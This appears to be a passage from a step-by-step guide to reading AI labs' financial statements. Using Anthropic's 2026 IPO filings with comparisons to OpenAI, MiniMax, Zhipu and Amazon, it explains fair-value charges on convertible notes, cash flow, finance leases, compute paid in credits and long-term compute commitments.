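If Anthropic had owned a fifth of the compute it used in the third quarter, at the same total cost, about $2.0 billion would have moved from rent to depreciation. Adjusted operating profit would still have been $2.5 billion, but adjusted operating profit before depreciation would have been at least $4.4 billion. If Anthropic starts to emphasize adjusted EBITDA after buying large numbers of chips, the new figure won't be comparable with its earlier adjusted profits.

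Leases may affect EBITDA sooner. By June 30 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Some of its power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, so the chip leases last about five years. If the chips have a useful life of six years, a five-year lease would cover 83% of that life and would normally count as a finance lease.

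At an interest rate of 8%, about 18% of the payments on a five-year finance lease are interest, which companies subtract after calculating operating profit. As Anthropic's finance leases begin, part of what it pays for compute may move from operating costs to interest. Its operating profit would improve even if it paid the same amount for the same machines, and so would its compute efficiency ratio if that ratio leaves out interest. To check whether a higher margin is real, a reader can add the interest on finance leases back to the cost of compute. Companies disclose this interest in the notes to their accounts.

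## Step 5: explain the gap between operating profit and net loss

Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, but its net loss was $104.0 billion. About nine tenths of that net loss is a charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments. The charge grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more.

### How a rising share price produces a loss

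Suppose an investor lends a lab $1 billion through a convertible note, which lets the investor take 100 million shares instead of repayment. The shares are worth $10 each on the day of the loan. This suits investors in a risky young company because they can ask for repayment if the shares fall and still gain if the shares rise.

A year later the shares are worth $30, so the investor can now exchange the note for $3 billion of shares. If the lab carries the note at fair value, roughly what it would sell for, the lab must raise this liability from $1 billion to $3 billion. Its assets haven't changed, so it records the extra $2 billion as a loss on its income statement.

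| $ billions | When the lab borrows | After the shares triple | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Note owed to the investor | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Shares issued to the investor | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Accumulated loss | 0 | −2 | −2 |

When the note converts, the lab revalues it one last time, removes the liability and records the same amount as share capital. No cash moves, and the lab doesn't reverse the earlier loss. But its equity is now $1 billion higher than before it borrowed, the same as if it had sold 100 million shares at $10 instead of borrowing, which would not have produced a loss.

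A falling share price has the opposite effect. If the shares dropped from $30 to $15 before conversion, the lab would report a gain of $1.5 billion. The Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, whose preferred shares worked in a similar way, reported a net loss of 43.9 billion yuan in 2017, after a charge of 54.1 billion yuan on those shares. In 2018 it listed in Hong Kong at a lower value than it had assumed, which gave it a gain of 12.5 billion yuan, almost as much as its profit for that year.

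### Which instruments get this treatment

Many convertible notes never cause a charge when the share price rises. If a note converts into a fixed number of shares and the company hasn't chosen to report it at fair value, it normally stays on the balance sheet under GAAP at about the amount borrowed.

A company can choose to carry the whole note at fair value instead. Or it may have to treat the right to convert as a derivative, a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, and revalue that part every quarter. This is common at private companies, where the number of shares the note converts into often depends on the price in a later funding round.

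| Instrument | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | No revaluation | No revaluation |
| Convertible note, fixed number of shares | Usually no revaluation | Usually no revaluation |
| Convertible note carried at fair value | Changes go through net income | Changes go through net income |
| Preferred shares that investors can make the company buy back | Usually no charge to net income | A liability, which companies often carry at fair value |
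| Rights to buy shares later on terms that may vary | Usually revalued through net income | Usually revalued through net income |

While a company is private, the fair value of its notes is an estimate. It depends partly on the price in the last funding round and how likely the company thinks a listing is. Cape Fear Advisors expected such estimates to be among the hardest judgments in a frontier lab's first public accounts.

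### Anthropic's $104.0 billion

Sacra gives Anthropic's net loss and fair-value charges for the third quarter and for the nine months to September. Subtracting one from the other gives the first half:

| 2026, $ millions | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −693 | −567 | −1,260 |
| Fair-value changes | −72,388 | −21,936 | −94,324 |
| Everything else | −7,667 | −788 | −8,455 |
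| **Net loss** | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 |

News reports attributed the first-half charge of $72.4 billion to the convertible notes alone. Sacra says the nine-month charge covers notes, derivative liabilities and other financing instruments. Since their first-half figures agree, the $72.4 billion probably covers all of these too, although notes may make up most of it.

The charge has little to do with the business, as a comparison with the previous year shows. Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2025 was $13 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026), which carries a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. A year later the net loss was six times as large. Nolan reports that the operating loss fell by two thirds over the same period, from $2.1 billion.

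The size of the charge fits the rise in Anthropic's valuation. Investors valued the company at $380 billion after February's funding round and at $900 billion just before May's new money came in, a gain of $520 billion. If Anthropic used valuations close to these at the start and end of the half-year, the holders of the notes and similar instruments received about a seventh of the gain.

### The other $8.5 billion

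The operating loss and fair-value changes leave $8.5 billion of the nine-month loss unexplained, and $7.7 billion of that fell in the first half. Sacra doesn't identify these costs, but Anthropic's other figures rule out the usual ones.

Ordinary interest is far too small to explain the gap. At 8% a year, Anthropic would have needed about $190 billion of debt to owe $7.7 billion of interest in six months. Tax is also too small, because 21% federal tax on its $1.6 billion adjusted operating profit for the half-year would be about $340 million. A cash cost of $7.7 billion would also be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's positive operating cash flow over the same months.

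That points to a non-cash cost of raising money. For example, a company can record an immediate loss if it issues a note for less than the note is worth that day, or if it replaces old notes with securities of higher value. Anthropic's value more than doubled in the first half, so a price agreed early in the year could have been far too low by the time a deal closed. This is an inference from the totals, which readers can check in the filing under other income and expense, below the operating result.

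Anthropic's adjusted net income gives a second clue. Eastmoney reports that it was $3.167 billion in the third quarter, when the net loss was $23.291 billion. If this measure leaves out the same two costs as adjusted operating income (stock pay and non-cash donations) as well as the fair-value changes, the steps between the two figures are, in millions of dollars:

- Net loss: −23,291
- Add back fair-value changes: +21,936
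- Add back stock-based compensation: +1,070
- Add back non-cash charitable contributions: +1,960
- Add back other items: +1,492
- Adjusted net income: 3,167

The $1,492 million is the amount needed to make the figures add up. So Anthropic apparently excluded about $1.5 billion of further costs in the third quarter, perhaps of the same kind as those in the first half.

Adjusted net income is also $704 million higher than adjusted operating income, which was $2.463 billion. The most likely reason is interest on Anthropic's cash and short-term investments, which totaled $131.9 billion at the end of September. At 4% a year, they would earn about $1.3 billion a quarter, and tax and other costs may have reduced that to $704 million.

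Adjusted net income makes the business look better than it is because it leaves out stock pay, as adjusted operating income does, and includes the interest Anthropic earns on money raised from investors.

### What the listing did to the notes

Notes issued by private companies usually convert into shares when the company goes public, and Anthropic's had been moving toward conversion for months. In October Mowshowitz described them as "already de facto converted". Cape Fear Advisors cite Amazon's first-quarter accounts, which show that its $8.0 billion of Anthropic notes were converting into nonvoting preferred stock.

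Preferred stock normally becomes common stock at an IPO. Anthropic has a nonvoting class of common stock, Class N, held mainly by its strategic business partners, so Amazon's stake is probably now Class N stock.

Anthropic's (2026) announcement that its IPO had closed doesn't mention the notes. According to the announcement, the shares were priced at $83 each, and the underwriters bought all the extra shares available to them, which raised the total from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

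Any notes still outstanding at the listing would have caused one more charge, for the rise in their value between September 30 and the day they converted. That charge could be more than $30 billion if the holders' share of each increase in Anthropic's value stayed at about a seventh. On that assumption, the third-quarter charge implies that the company was worth roughly $1.1 trillion at the end of September. The IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including nearly $120 billion of new money, which doesn't count toward the increase.

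Anthropic could therefore report another huge net loss for the fourth quarter, even if its business did well. After that, the charges should mostly stop. Amazon has also promised Anthropic a credit facility, which opens in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Anthropic would have issued convertible notes for money it drew before the listing, but it issues common stock for money it draws afterward, so new borrowing won't restart the charges. The balance sheet for December 31 will show whether any notes are left.

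### Amazon's side of the entry

When a note rises in value, the company that issued it loses as much as the holder gains. Amazon reported that its stakes in private companies rose in value by $12.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, mainly because of its Anthropic preferred stock. Cape Fear Advisors, writing before Anthropic's filing, expected Anthropic's accounts to show a corresponding loss.

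However, much of Amazon's $12.3 billion may have no counterpart in Anthropic's net loss for the quarter, because under US GAAP Anthropic normally records no loss when its preferred stock becomes more valuable. Anthropic more likely recorded the matching charges earlier, while Amazon still held notes.

The timing differs because Anthropic records changes in the value of its notes every quarter, while Amazon keeps gains on them out of its net income until they convert. Once Amazon holds preferred stock, it raises the stock's recorded value when Anthropic sells similar shares at a higher price. February's funding round set a new price in the first quarter, and May's set a much higher one in the second.

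Gains like these can distort an investor's profit as much as the charges distort a lab's. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon reported net income of $21.2 billion, which included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Amazon hadn't sold those shares, and the gains didn't come from its shops or data centers. Anyone who removes the charge from Anthropic's results should also remove the gain from Amazon's.

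### MiniMax and Zhipu under international rules

Under IFRS, preferred shares can have the same effect as Anthropic's notes. If investors can make the company buy back their shares, it usually has to treat them as debt. Many Chinese start-ups have issued shares on these terms, and they often report very large losses just before they list.

The Chinese AI labs MiniMax and Zhipu both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their 2025 results include the final rise in the companies' value before listing. MiniMax reports in US dollars and Zhipu in yuan.

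| Millions | Revenue | Reported net loss | Adjusted net loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2024 | $31 | $465 | $244 | $221 |
| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 | $1,872 | $251 | $1,621 |
| Zhipu, 2024 | ¥312 | ¥2,958 | ¥2,466 | ¥492 |
| Zhipu, 2025 | ¥724 | ¥4,718 | ¥3,182 | ¥1,536 |

Revaluing investors' shares accounts for almost all of the difference at MiniMax in 2025. Adjusted net loss also leaves out stock pay and some listing costs, so it is smaller than the net loss would be if only the revaluation were left out.

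MiniMax's reported loss quadrupled in 2025, which makes the company seem to be in far deeper trouble than a year earlier. But its adjusted loss hardly changed while its revenue more than doubled, which suggests that it was growing without losing much more money.

Two thirds of Zhipu's reported loss remains after the adjustments, so most of it came from running the business. The adjusted loss also grew by 29%. Both companies were still far from covering their costs. MiniMax's adjusted loss was about three times its revenue, and Zhipu's was more than four times its revenue.

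The preferred shares became ordinary shares when the companies listed, so this charge can affect their 2026 accounts only for the first few days of January. A sharp fall in either company's reported loss for 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that its business had improved.

### Whether the charge can be ignored

A senior analyst at the research firm PitchBook attributed most of Anthropic's first-half loss to accounting changes tied to its valuation, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Mowshowitz also attributed the loss to the shares going up, and called Anthropic profitable. They are right to leave the charge out when judging whether customers pay enough to cover the costs of running a lab. The charge would have been the same if Anthropic had served twice as many customers at half the cost, as long as investors valued the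 company the same.

The charge does measure a real loss to the other owners of the lab in the example, though. Suppose they hold 900 million shares, and the whole lab is worth $30 billion after the share price triples. If the lab had taken out an ordinary loan, it would owe $1 billion and they would have $29 billion. Because it issued a convertible note, the investor can take a tenth of the company, worth $3 billion, which leaves the other owners with $27 billion. The $2 billion difference equals the charge.

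But the investors would also have $27 billion if the lab had sold them 100 million new shares at $10 instead of issuing the note, and the accounts would then show no loss. Anthropic has sold many ordinary and preferred shares to investors who later made large gains, and it recorded no charge for most of those gains. The net loss therefore includes only part of what Anthropic's owners gave up to raise money, and which part depends on the legal form of each deal.

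The number of shares after all conversions is more useful than the charge for deciding what an Anthropic share is worth. As with stock pay in Step 3, a value per share based on that number already accounts for the dilution, so deducting the charge too would count it twice. However, Anthropic can stop issuing convertible notes, unlike stock grants.

The charge can still have practical effects. To join the S&P 500, an index of large US companies that many funds copy, a company has long needed positive total GAAP net income over its last four quarters. Under that rule, Anthropic's 2026 losses would keep it out until it had reported a full year without them.

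### The costs below the operating line that do count

Interest on debt is a real cost, as CoreWeave's accounts showed in Step 4. Some convertible notes pay interest too. Under fair-value accounting, a company may include that interest in the fair-value change instead of showing it separately, so a reader who removes the whole change may also be removing interest costs.

Interest income will matter more for Anthropic in the short run. The IPO and the private sale of shares brought in about $118 billion, on top of the $131.9 billion it already had. Before fees and spending, the total is nearly $250 billion. At 4% a year, that would earn about $2.5 billion a quarter, roughly the same as Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter.

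Anthropic could thus report a net profit in 2027 while still making an operating loss. The interest would be real income, but it would shrink as Anthropic spent its cash on compute. A reader should subtract the interest income before treating a first net profit as evidence that the models pay for themselves.

Tax is small for most AI labs because they can set past losses against future profits. A company that has lost money for years normally gives these future tax savings no value in its accounts, because it may never earn enough to use them. When lasting profits become likely, it records the savings all at once as income. Uber did this in the last quarter of 2024, and the tax entry made up $6.4 billion of its $6.9 billion net income.

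## Step 6: compare the profit with the cash

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, but its operating cash flow in the same period was $3.93 billion. The difference comes from costs that used no cash, the timing of payments, and interest on money raised from investors. The sixth step is to separate these items, because only some of them will last.

### How a loss can bring in cash and a profit can use it up

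Suppose a lab signs up 1,000 customers on the first day of every month. Each pays $1,200 in advance for a year's access and costs the lab $120 a month to serve. The lab earns $100 of revenue a month from each customer, so it loses $20 a month on every one.

In its first year the lab receives $14.4 million and pays $9.4 million in costs. It reports a loss of about $1.6 million, but its bank balance rises by $5.0 million. In the second year nobody new signs up and all 12,000 customers renew. The lab again receives $14.4 million, but serving everyone for the full year costs $17.3 million. Its cash falls by $2.9 million, which is also its loss for the year. Prepayments kept its cash flow positive only while the number of customers was growing.

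Late payment has the opposite effect. Suppose a second lab's revenue grows from $60 million in January to $100 million in March. Its costs are 80% of revenue and it pays them at once, but its customers pay two months after they use the service. In March it makes a profit of $20 million, but it pays out $80 million and collects only January's $60 million, so its cash falls by $20 million. The faster this lab grows, the more cash it needs, and it could fail while reporting a profit every month.

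A profitable company can also run short of cash by buying machines. As Step 4 explained, it pays for a chip years before the last of the chip's depreciation appears on the income statement.

### From Anthropic's net loss to its operating cash flow

The bridge in the table below goes line by line from Anthropic's net loss to its operating cash flow, using the method from the opening example. Most of the figures come from earlier steps. Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), a ChatGPT-written summary of the October filing, gives the figures for stock pay (about $2.2 billion in the first half) and "other expense" below the operating line ($8.757 billion). ChatGPT can misread a filing, but the summary's figures for revenue, operating loss and net loss match those in other reports.

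The other expense is $1.09 billion more than the $7.7 billion left unexplained in Step 5, so Anthropic must have had about that much income offsetting part of the expense. Almost all of that income was probably interest on its savings.

| 2026, $ millions | First half | Third quarter | Nine months | Will it repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Net loss** | −80,748 | −23,291 | −104,039 | |
| Add back fair-value changes | +72,388 | +21,936 | +94,324 | Mostly not after the listing |
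| Add back stock pay and non-cash donations | +2,313 | +3,030 | +5,343 | Yes |
| Add back other expense | +8,757 | +1,492 | +10,249 | Probably not |
| Everything else | +1,219 | about −500 | about +720 | Varies with timing |
| **Operating cash flow** | 3,929 | about 2,670 | about 6,600 | |

The nine-month cash figure comes from Sacra, and subtracting the first half from it gives the third quarter. The table assumes that none of the other expense used cash, which fits the explanation in Step 5 that it was a cost of raising money. If some of it used cash, the "everything else" row would be higher by that amount.

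The two largest items will matter least in future. The fair-value changes never affected operating cash flow, and their disappearance won't either. Stock pay, however, will continue, and it saves Anthropic cash every quarter.

"Everything else" covers four things:

- Depreciation, which always adds to this row because the cash went out when the company bought the equipment.
- Customer payments, which add to it when customers pay early and reduce it when they pay late.
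- Anthropic's own unpaid bills, which add to it when they grow.
- Compute that Anthropic paid for with credits or shares.

This row added $1.2 billion in the first half and took away about $500 million in the third quarter. Since depreciation can't be negative, the timing of payments probably used up cash in the third quarter, which is normal when a company grows fast. If customers took a month on average to pay, Anthropic's unpaid invoices would have risen by about $2.3 billion between the first and second quarters, and by another $1.8 billion between the second and third. An increase in what Anthropic owed its own suppliers would have offset part of that.

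Some of Anthropic's customers pay before they use the service, and others pay after. According to Sacra, subscriptions, which customers pay for in advance, provided 21% of revenue in the first nine months. The other 79% came from usage, which large customers commonly pay for after an invoice. Sacra also reports that Anthropic had $13.8 billion in signed but unfulfilled contracts at the end of September, up from $10.8 billion in June. This figure doesn't measure prepayments, because a customer can sign a contract without paying yet.

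A company can also raise its operating cash flow for a quarter by paying its suppliers more slowly. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter. If it paid for each month's compute a month later, it paid about $1.7 billion of that in October. Nothing suggests that Anthropic delayed payments to improve its results, but ordinary payment terms could account for more than half of the quarter's operating cash flow. The line for unpaid bills in the cash flow statement shows the size of this effect, which should reverse once spending stops growing.

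### How much of the cash came from customers

Under GAAP, interest received counts as operating cash flow. Anthropic's interest and similar income came to about $1.1 billion in the first half and, on the estimate in Step 5, $0.7 billion in the third quarter, after tax and other costs. That is about a quarter of its operating cash flow in each period.

Paying staff in shares helped more. The table below removes both items to estimate what Anthropic's operations would have brought in without any savings and with staff paid entirely in cash.

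| 2026, $ billions | First half | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Less interest and similar income | −1.1 | −0.7 | −1.8 |
| Less stock pay | −2.2 | −1.1 | −3.3 |
| **Cash from customers after all pay** | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

On this strict test, Anthropic still took in more than it spent, but only by about 5% of revenue. Its GAAP operating loss of $1.26 billion for the nine months looks worse mainly because it includes the $2 billion donation charge, which used no cash.

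Anthropic's operating cash flow was also $8.6 billion higher than in the first nine months of 2025, when it was minus $2 billion. In that period, its compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion, $1.8 billion more than its revenue, so it was losing money even before paying salaries. Its revenue was $30.7 billion higher a year later, so operating cash flow rose by 28 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

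Interest will make up a larger share of operating cash flow from now on. After the listing, Anthropic could earn about $2.5 billion a quarter on its savings (Step 5), almost as much as its whole operating cash flow in the third quarter. It could therefore report positive operating cash flow in 2027 even if its customers only just covered its costs. A reader can subtract the interest before comparing 2027 with 2026.

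### Compute paid for with credits or shares

AI labs have an unusual way of saving cash, because their largest suppliers are often their investors. A cloud company can invest in a lab by giving it computing credits in exchange for shares. When the lab uses the credits, it records a compute expense but pays no cash. A lab can also pay a supplier directly in new shares, or sell the supplier shares for cash and then spend that cash on the supplier's compute.

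All these arrangements reduce operating profit by the same amount, but they have different effects on cash flow. Here a lab uses $100 million of compute:

| How the lab pays, $ millions | Compute expense | Operating cash flow | Financing cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cash from its customers | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| With credits it received for shares | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| With new shares | 100 | 0 | 0 |
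| With cash from selling the supplier $100 million of shares | 100 | −100 | +100 |

In each of the last three cases, the lab exchanges $100 million of shares for $100 million of compute. But its operating cash flow is $100 million lower in the third than in the other two, because the money passed through its bank account. Two labs with the same costs can report very different operating cash flows if one received its funding in credits and the other in dollars.

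Both types of deal are common. In 2023 Semafor reported that a large part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI came as cloud credits. Google's 2026 plan to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic combined cash and compute. AMD agreed in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside a chip deal, according to a news brief published with The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. If AMD pays in cash and Anthropic spends it on AMD's chips, Anthropic will record the money as a financing inflow when it arrives and as an operating or investing outflow when it leaves.

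Any credits that Anthropic used in the first half are included in the bridge's $1.2 billion of "everything else". That is small compared with the $8.9 billion it recorded for compute and infrastructure, so credits probably didn't produce most of the positive cash flow. Credits could have exceeded $1.2 billion only if slow-paying customers or other items offset the excess.

Companies must list large non-cash transactions alongside the cash flow statement, usually under a heading such as "non-cash investing and financing activities". Credits and shares used to pay suppliers may appear there. To compare two labs, a reader can subtract the value of the compute bought with those credits and shares from each lab's operating cash flow.

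### What "cash-flow positive" leaves open

"Cash-flow positive" has no accounting definition, so a lab can use it to mean positive operating cash flow or positive free cash flow. The invented lab in the opening example was cash-flow positive by the first definition but not the second. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, the choice made little difference. Tully reports capital expenditure of $482 million, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. That was 21% of revenue, compared with an adjusted operating margin of 10%.

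The period matters too. Anthropic made all of its first-half profit in the second quarter, so its operating cash flow may have been negative in the first quarter but positive for the half-year. A company could reach the target in a quarter when customers renewed annual contracts and still miss it for the year.

Finance leases are the largest gap in both operating cash flow and free cash flow. As Step 4 explained, accountants treat a finance lease like a loan to buy the machines. The interest in each payment reduces operating cash flow, but the rest counts as repaying debt and goes into the financing section. The machines never appear in capital expenditure, so neither measure includes that part of the payment.

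In the Step 4 example, the lab pays $100 million a quarter for four years for the same chips under either type of lease. Under an operating lease, the full $100 million reduces operating cash flow. Under a finance lease, only the $27 million of interest does so in the first quarter, and the other $73 million reduces neither operating cash flow nor free cash flow. Over the four years, free cash flow is about $1.36 billion higher under the finance lease.

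This could soon affect Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the company's plan to replace costly short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, including chips that it leases for dedicated data centers. Suppose it replaced the $5.0 billion it spent on short-term compute in the third quarter with five-year finance leases at $4.0 billion a quarter. It would save $1.0 billion a quarter. But only about 18% of the lease payments would be interest on average, and the rest would be principal, which companies list in the financing section. Its operating cash flow would therefore improve by about $4.3 billion a quarter. To correct for this, a reader can subtract "principal payments on finance leases" from free cash flow.

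Buying equipment on credit has a similar effect. If the seller finances the purchase, it doesn't appear in capital expenditure, and the lab's later repayments count as financing cash flows. If the lab has received machines but not yet paid for them when the quarter ends, the payment appears in a later quarter.

Other companies may also buy the equipment on the lab's behalf. In an earlier analysis, Cape Fear Advisors describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, roughly ten times Anthropic's free cash flow for the first half of the year. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it, and the details are spread across the filings of four other companies. The debt isn't Anthropic's, but if Anthropic had bought the chips itself, its free cash flow would have been deeply negative. Instead, it will pay for them gradually through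 the lease, and how much those payments reduce free cash flow depends on how accountants classify them.

### Money from investors

Money from selling shares or borrowing counts as financing, so it is not included in operating cash flow or free cash flow. It is included in a company's bank balance, along with cash from every other source. At the end of June, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Williams. Almost all of that came from investors. Anthropic's operating cash flow for the half-year was only 3% of the $131.7 billion it held in cash and short-term investments.

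Mowshowitz compares the roughly $141 billion Anthropic had raised with the $131 billion it still held, and concludes that it had "spent very little money". The difference, about $9 billion, is a fair estimate of the net cash Anthropic had used since its founding in 2021, including spending on equipment. It is less exact than a cash flow statement because it depends on how much of the funding arrived as cash rather than credits.

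The same accounts show that a fall in cash doesn't always mean a company is burning money. Between June 30 and September 30, Anthropic's cash and cash equivalents fell by $16.8 billion, from $112.4 billion to $95.6 billion, while its short-term investments rose by $17.0 billion. It had moved money from one kind of account to another, and the total of the two rose by about $0.2 billion.

Anthropic's operations brought in about $2.7 billion during the quarter, but its cash rose only slightly, so roughly $2.5 billion must have gone out in other ways, such as equipment purchases, lease payments or tax on employees' shares. If all of it went on equipment, free cash flow for the quarter was close to zero. If Anthropic also raised money during the quarter, even more went out.

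### Forecasts of when the labs would break even

Reporters often give the date when a lab expects to become cash-flow positive, usually from investor presentations that don't define the term. Early in 2026, The Information reported that Anthropic had moved its expected date for positive cash flow from 2027 to 2028, even though it had raised its 2026 revenue forecast to as much as $18 billion. In June, a Futurum Group note still listed positive cash flow among the company's projections. A few weeks later, Anthropic finished a half-year with positive operating and free cash flow.

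The forecast was too cautious mainly because revenue grew so fast. Anthropic's revenue over nine months was $33.2 billion, nearly twice what it had reportedly expected for the whole year. Spending couldn't rise as quickly because Anthropic had booked most of its compute well in advance and had planned for much lower demand. Some of the surplus therefore came from delayed spending. In the third quarter, when Anthropic bought expensive short-term capacity to catch up, its operating cash flow fell from 24% of revenue to 16%.

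The 2028 forecast could still prove right in some sense. Anthropic's free cash flow could turn negative again in 2027 if it buys many of its own chips, or if payments on its long-term contracts grow faster than its revenue. Step 7 covers those contracts.

In March 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to become cash-flow positive in 2029, when it expected revenue to exceed $125 billion. By early 2026 the reported date had moved to 2030.

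OpenAI's expected cash burn before that date grew much more. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously forecast. In December, analysts at Deutsche Bank estimated OpenAI's cumulative negative free cash flow from 2024 to 2029 at $143 billion. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had added more than $100 billion to its forecast of cash burn through 2030. If both reports from The Information used the same definition of burn, OpenAI expected to use more than $200 billion before its operations generated enough cash to cover its investments. These are forecasts, and the section on OpenAI's accounts covers its actual spending.

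The total cash a lab expects to use matters more than the date in judging whether it can break even. A lab that expects to break even in 2030 after using $20 billion may already have the money, while one that needs $200 billion has to keep persuading investors for years. A delay is also expensive when a lab is spending heavily. The September 2025 forecast reportedly included $45 billion of cash burn for 2028, so one more year at that rate would have raised the $115 billion total by about 40%.

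## Step 7: set the profit against the lab's spending commitments

By November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion on compute and infrastructure over the next two decades. None of that future spending appears in its profit figures, because companies record the cost of a service only when they receive it. The last step is to find these commitments and work out how much revenue the lab needs to meet them.

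### Why signing a contract doesn't change the profit

Suppose the invented lab from the opening example signs a contract on the last day of its quarter to buy $500 million of compute a quarter for five years, starting in two years. The lab has promised to pay $10 billion, or ten quarters of revenue, but all eight of its results stay the same. If the supplier asks for a deposit, the lab's cash falls but its profit doesn't. The expense starts when the capacity arrives, and it lowers operating profit by $500 million a quarter.

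If a lab expects a contract to cost more than it brings in, IFRS normally requires the lab to record the loss immediately. US GAAP usually lets the lab wait until it ends the contract or stops using the contracted capacity.

### Where to find the contracts

Companies describe these contracts in the notes to their accounts, usually under "commitments and contingencies". The simplest notes list minimum payments by year. For example, the note for the design software company Figma, reproduced in edgar.tools' *Commitments and Contingencies*, shows $498 million of non-cancellable purchases, with yearly payments peaking at $135 million in 2027 and falling to $48 million in 2030.

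A commitment to buy a service, such as cloud computing, stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. A lease (Step 4) goes on the balance sheet only once the supplier hands over the machines or buildings. Before that, it appears only in the notes, so Anthropic's liabilities didn't include the $321.4 billion of leases it had signed but not started by June 30. Global Data Center Hub points out that the capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets, and that Anthropic's promise to pay lets those companies finance it.

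The European Central Bank estimated that large technology companies had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026 and warned that these commitments can act like debt, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026).

Until 2021 the SEC made most listed companies put their debts, leases and purchase obligations into one table. It now requires only a discussion of major cash needs, so readers may have to add up the commitments themselves. Some may also appear in suppliers' filings. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year Anthropic lease at a Kentucky data center in the accounts of TeraWulf, which owns the site. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are much larger, but those companies report them only within totals for all customers.

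### Anthropic's October and November totals

Anthropic's October filing left the total for its spending commitments blank, as Rijo notes, so reporters added up the contracts it described. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases. The same magazine published a different figure that day in Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

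Anthropic published its own total a week later, in the November 2 amendment, and raised it slightly on November 10.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | At least $475 billion | Kahn's sum of cloud purchases |
| October 26 | Up to $567 billion | Forlini's figure for compute |
| October 26 | Up to $750 billion | Kahn's sum, with chip leases |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total for purchases and leases, including deals signed after September 30 |
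| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same, updated |

The October and November totals for Anthropic's commitments cover different contracts, so only some of the $145 billion increase in a week was new. Google's part rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

Google is the largest of the three big cloud suppliers. Anthropic must also pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity.

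The payments are uneven. The table uses the November 10 figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026):

| Period | Commitments ($ billions) | Average per year ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

For comparison, Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $40 billion a year.

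Actual spending could be higher than the total. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that have no fixed dollar amount, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It also secures some data center space early and waits to commit to chips until it knows what it needs, so part of the total pays for buildings that will need more spending before models can run in them.

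### How much Anthropic could cancel

Some long-term compute contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. Others let one side leave, or take effect only if the supplier meets certain conditions, such as raising the money to build.

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that Anthropic or its supplier can end, or that still depend on conditions. The other $681.6 billion, or 76%, is the best available figure for the spending commitments Anthropic can't cancel.

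The SpaceX contracts make that figure less certain. Cape Fear Advisors put them at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery and report that either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. But only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due by September 2027, less than two months of SpaceX's full fees. Anthropic therefore either left the fees after the first possible exit out of its total or counted them as firm. If it counted them as firm, it could avoid more than the $213.8 billion.

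Kahn's October total probably includes the SpaceX fees for the full term. It contains $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX together. If the Amazon and Microsoft minimums were the same in October as in November, about $120 billion of that was for SpaceX.

### What fixed costs do to profit

Suppose a lab has $100 of revenue, $60 of committed compute and $25 of other costs, for a profit of $15. If revenue is 20% lower, it still pays the $60 and the $25, so it loses $5. A lab that could cut its compute in line with demand would pay $48 for compute and make a $7 profit.

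Fixed costs also raise profit when demand grows to fill capacity that a lab has already paid for. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later.

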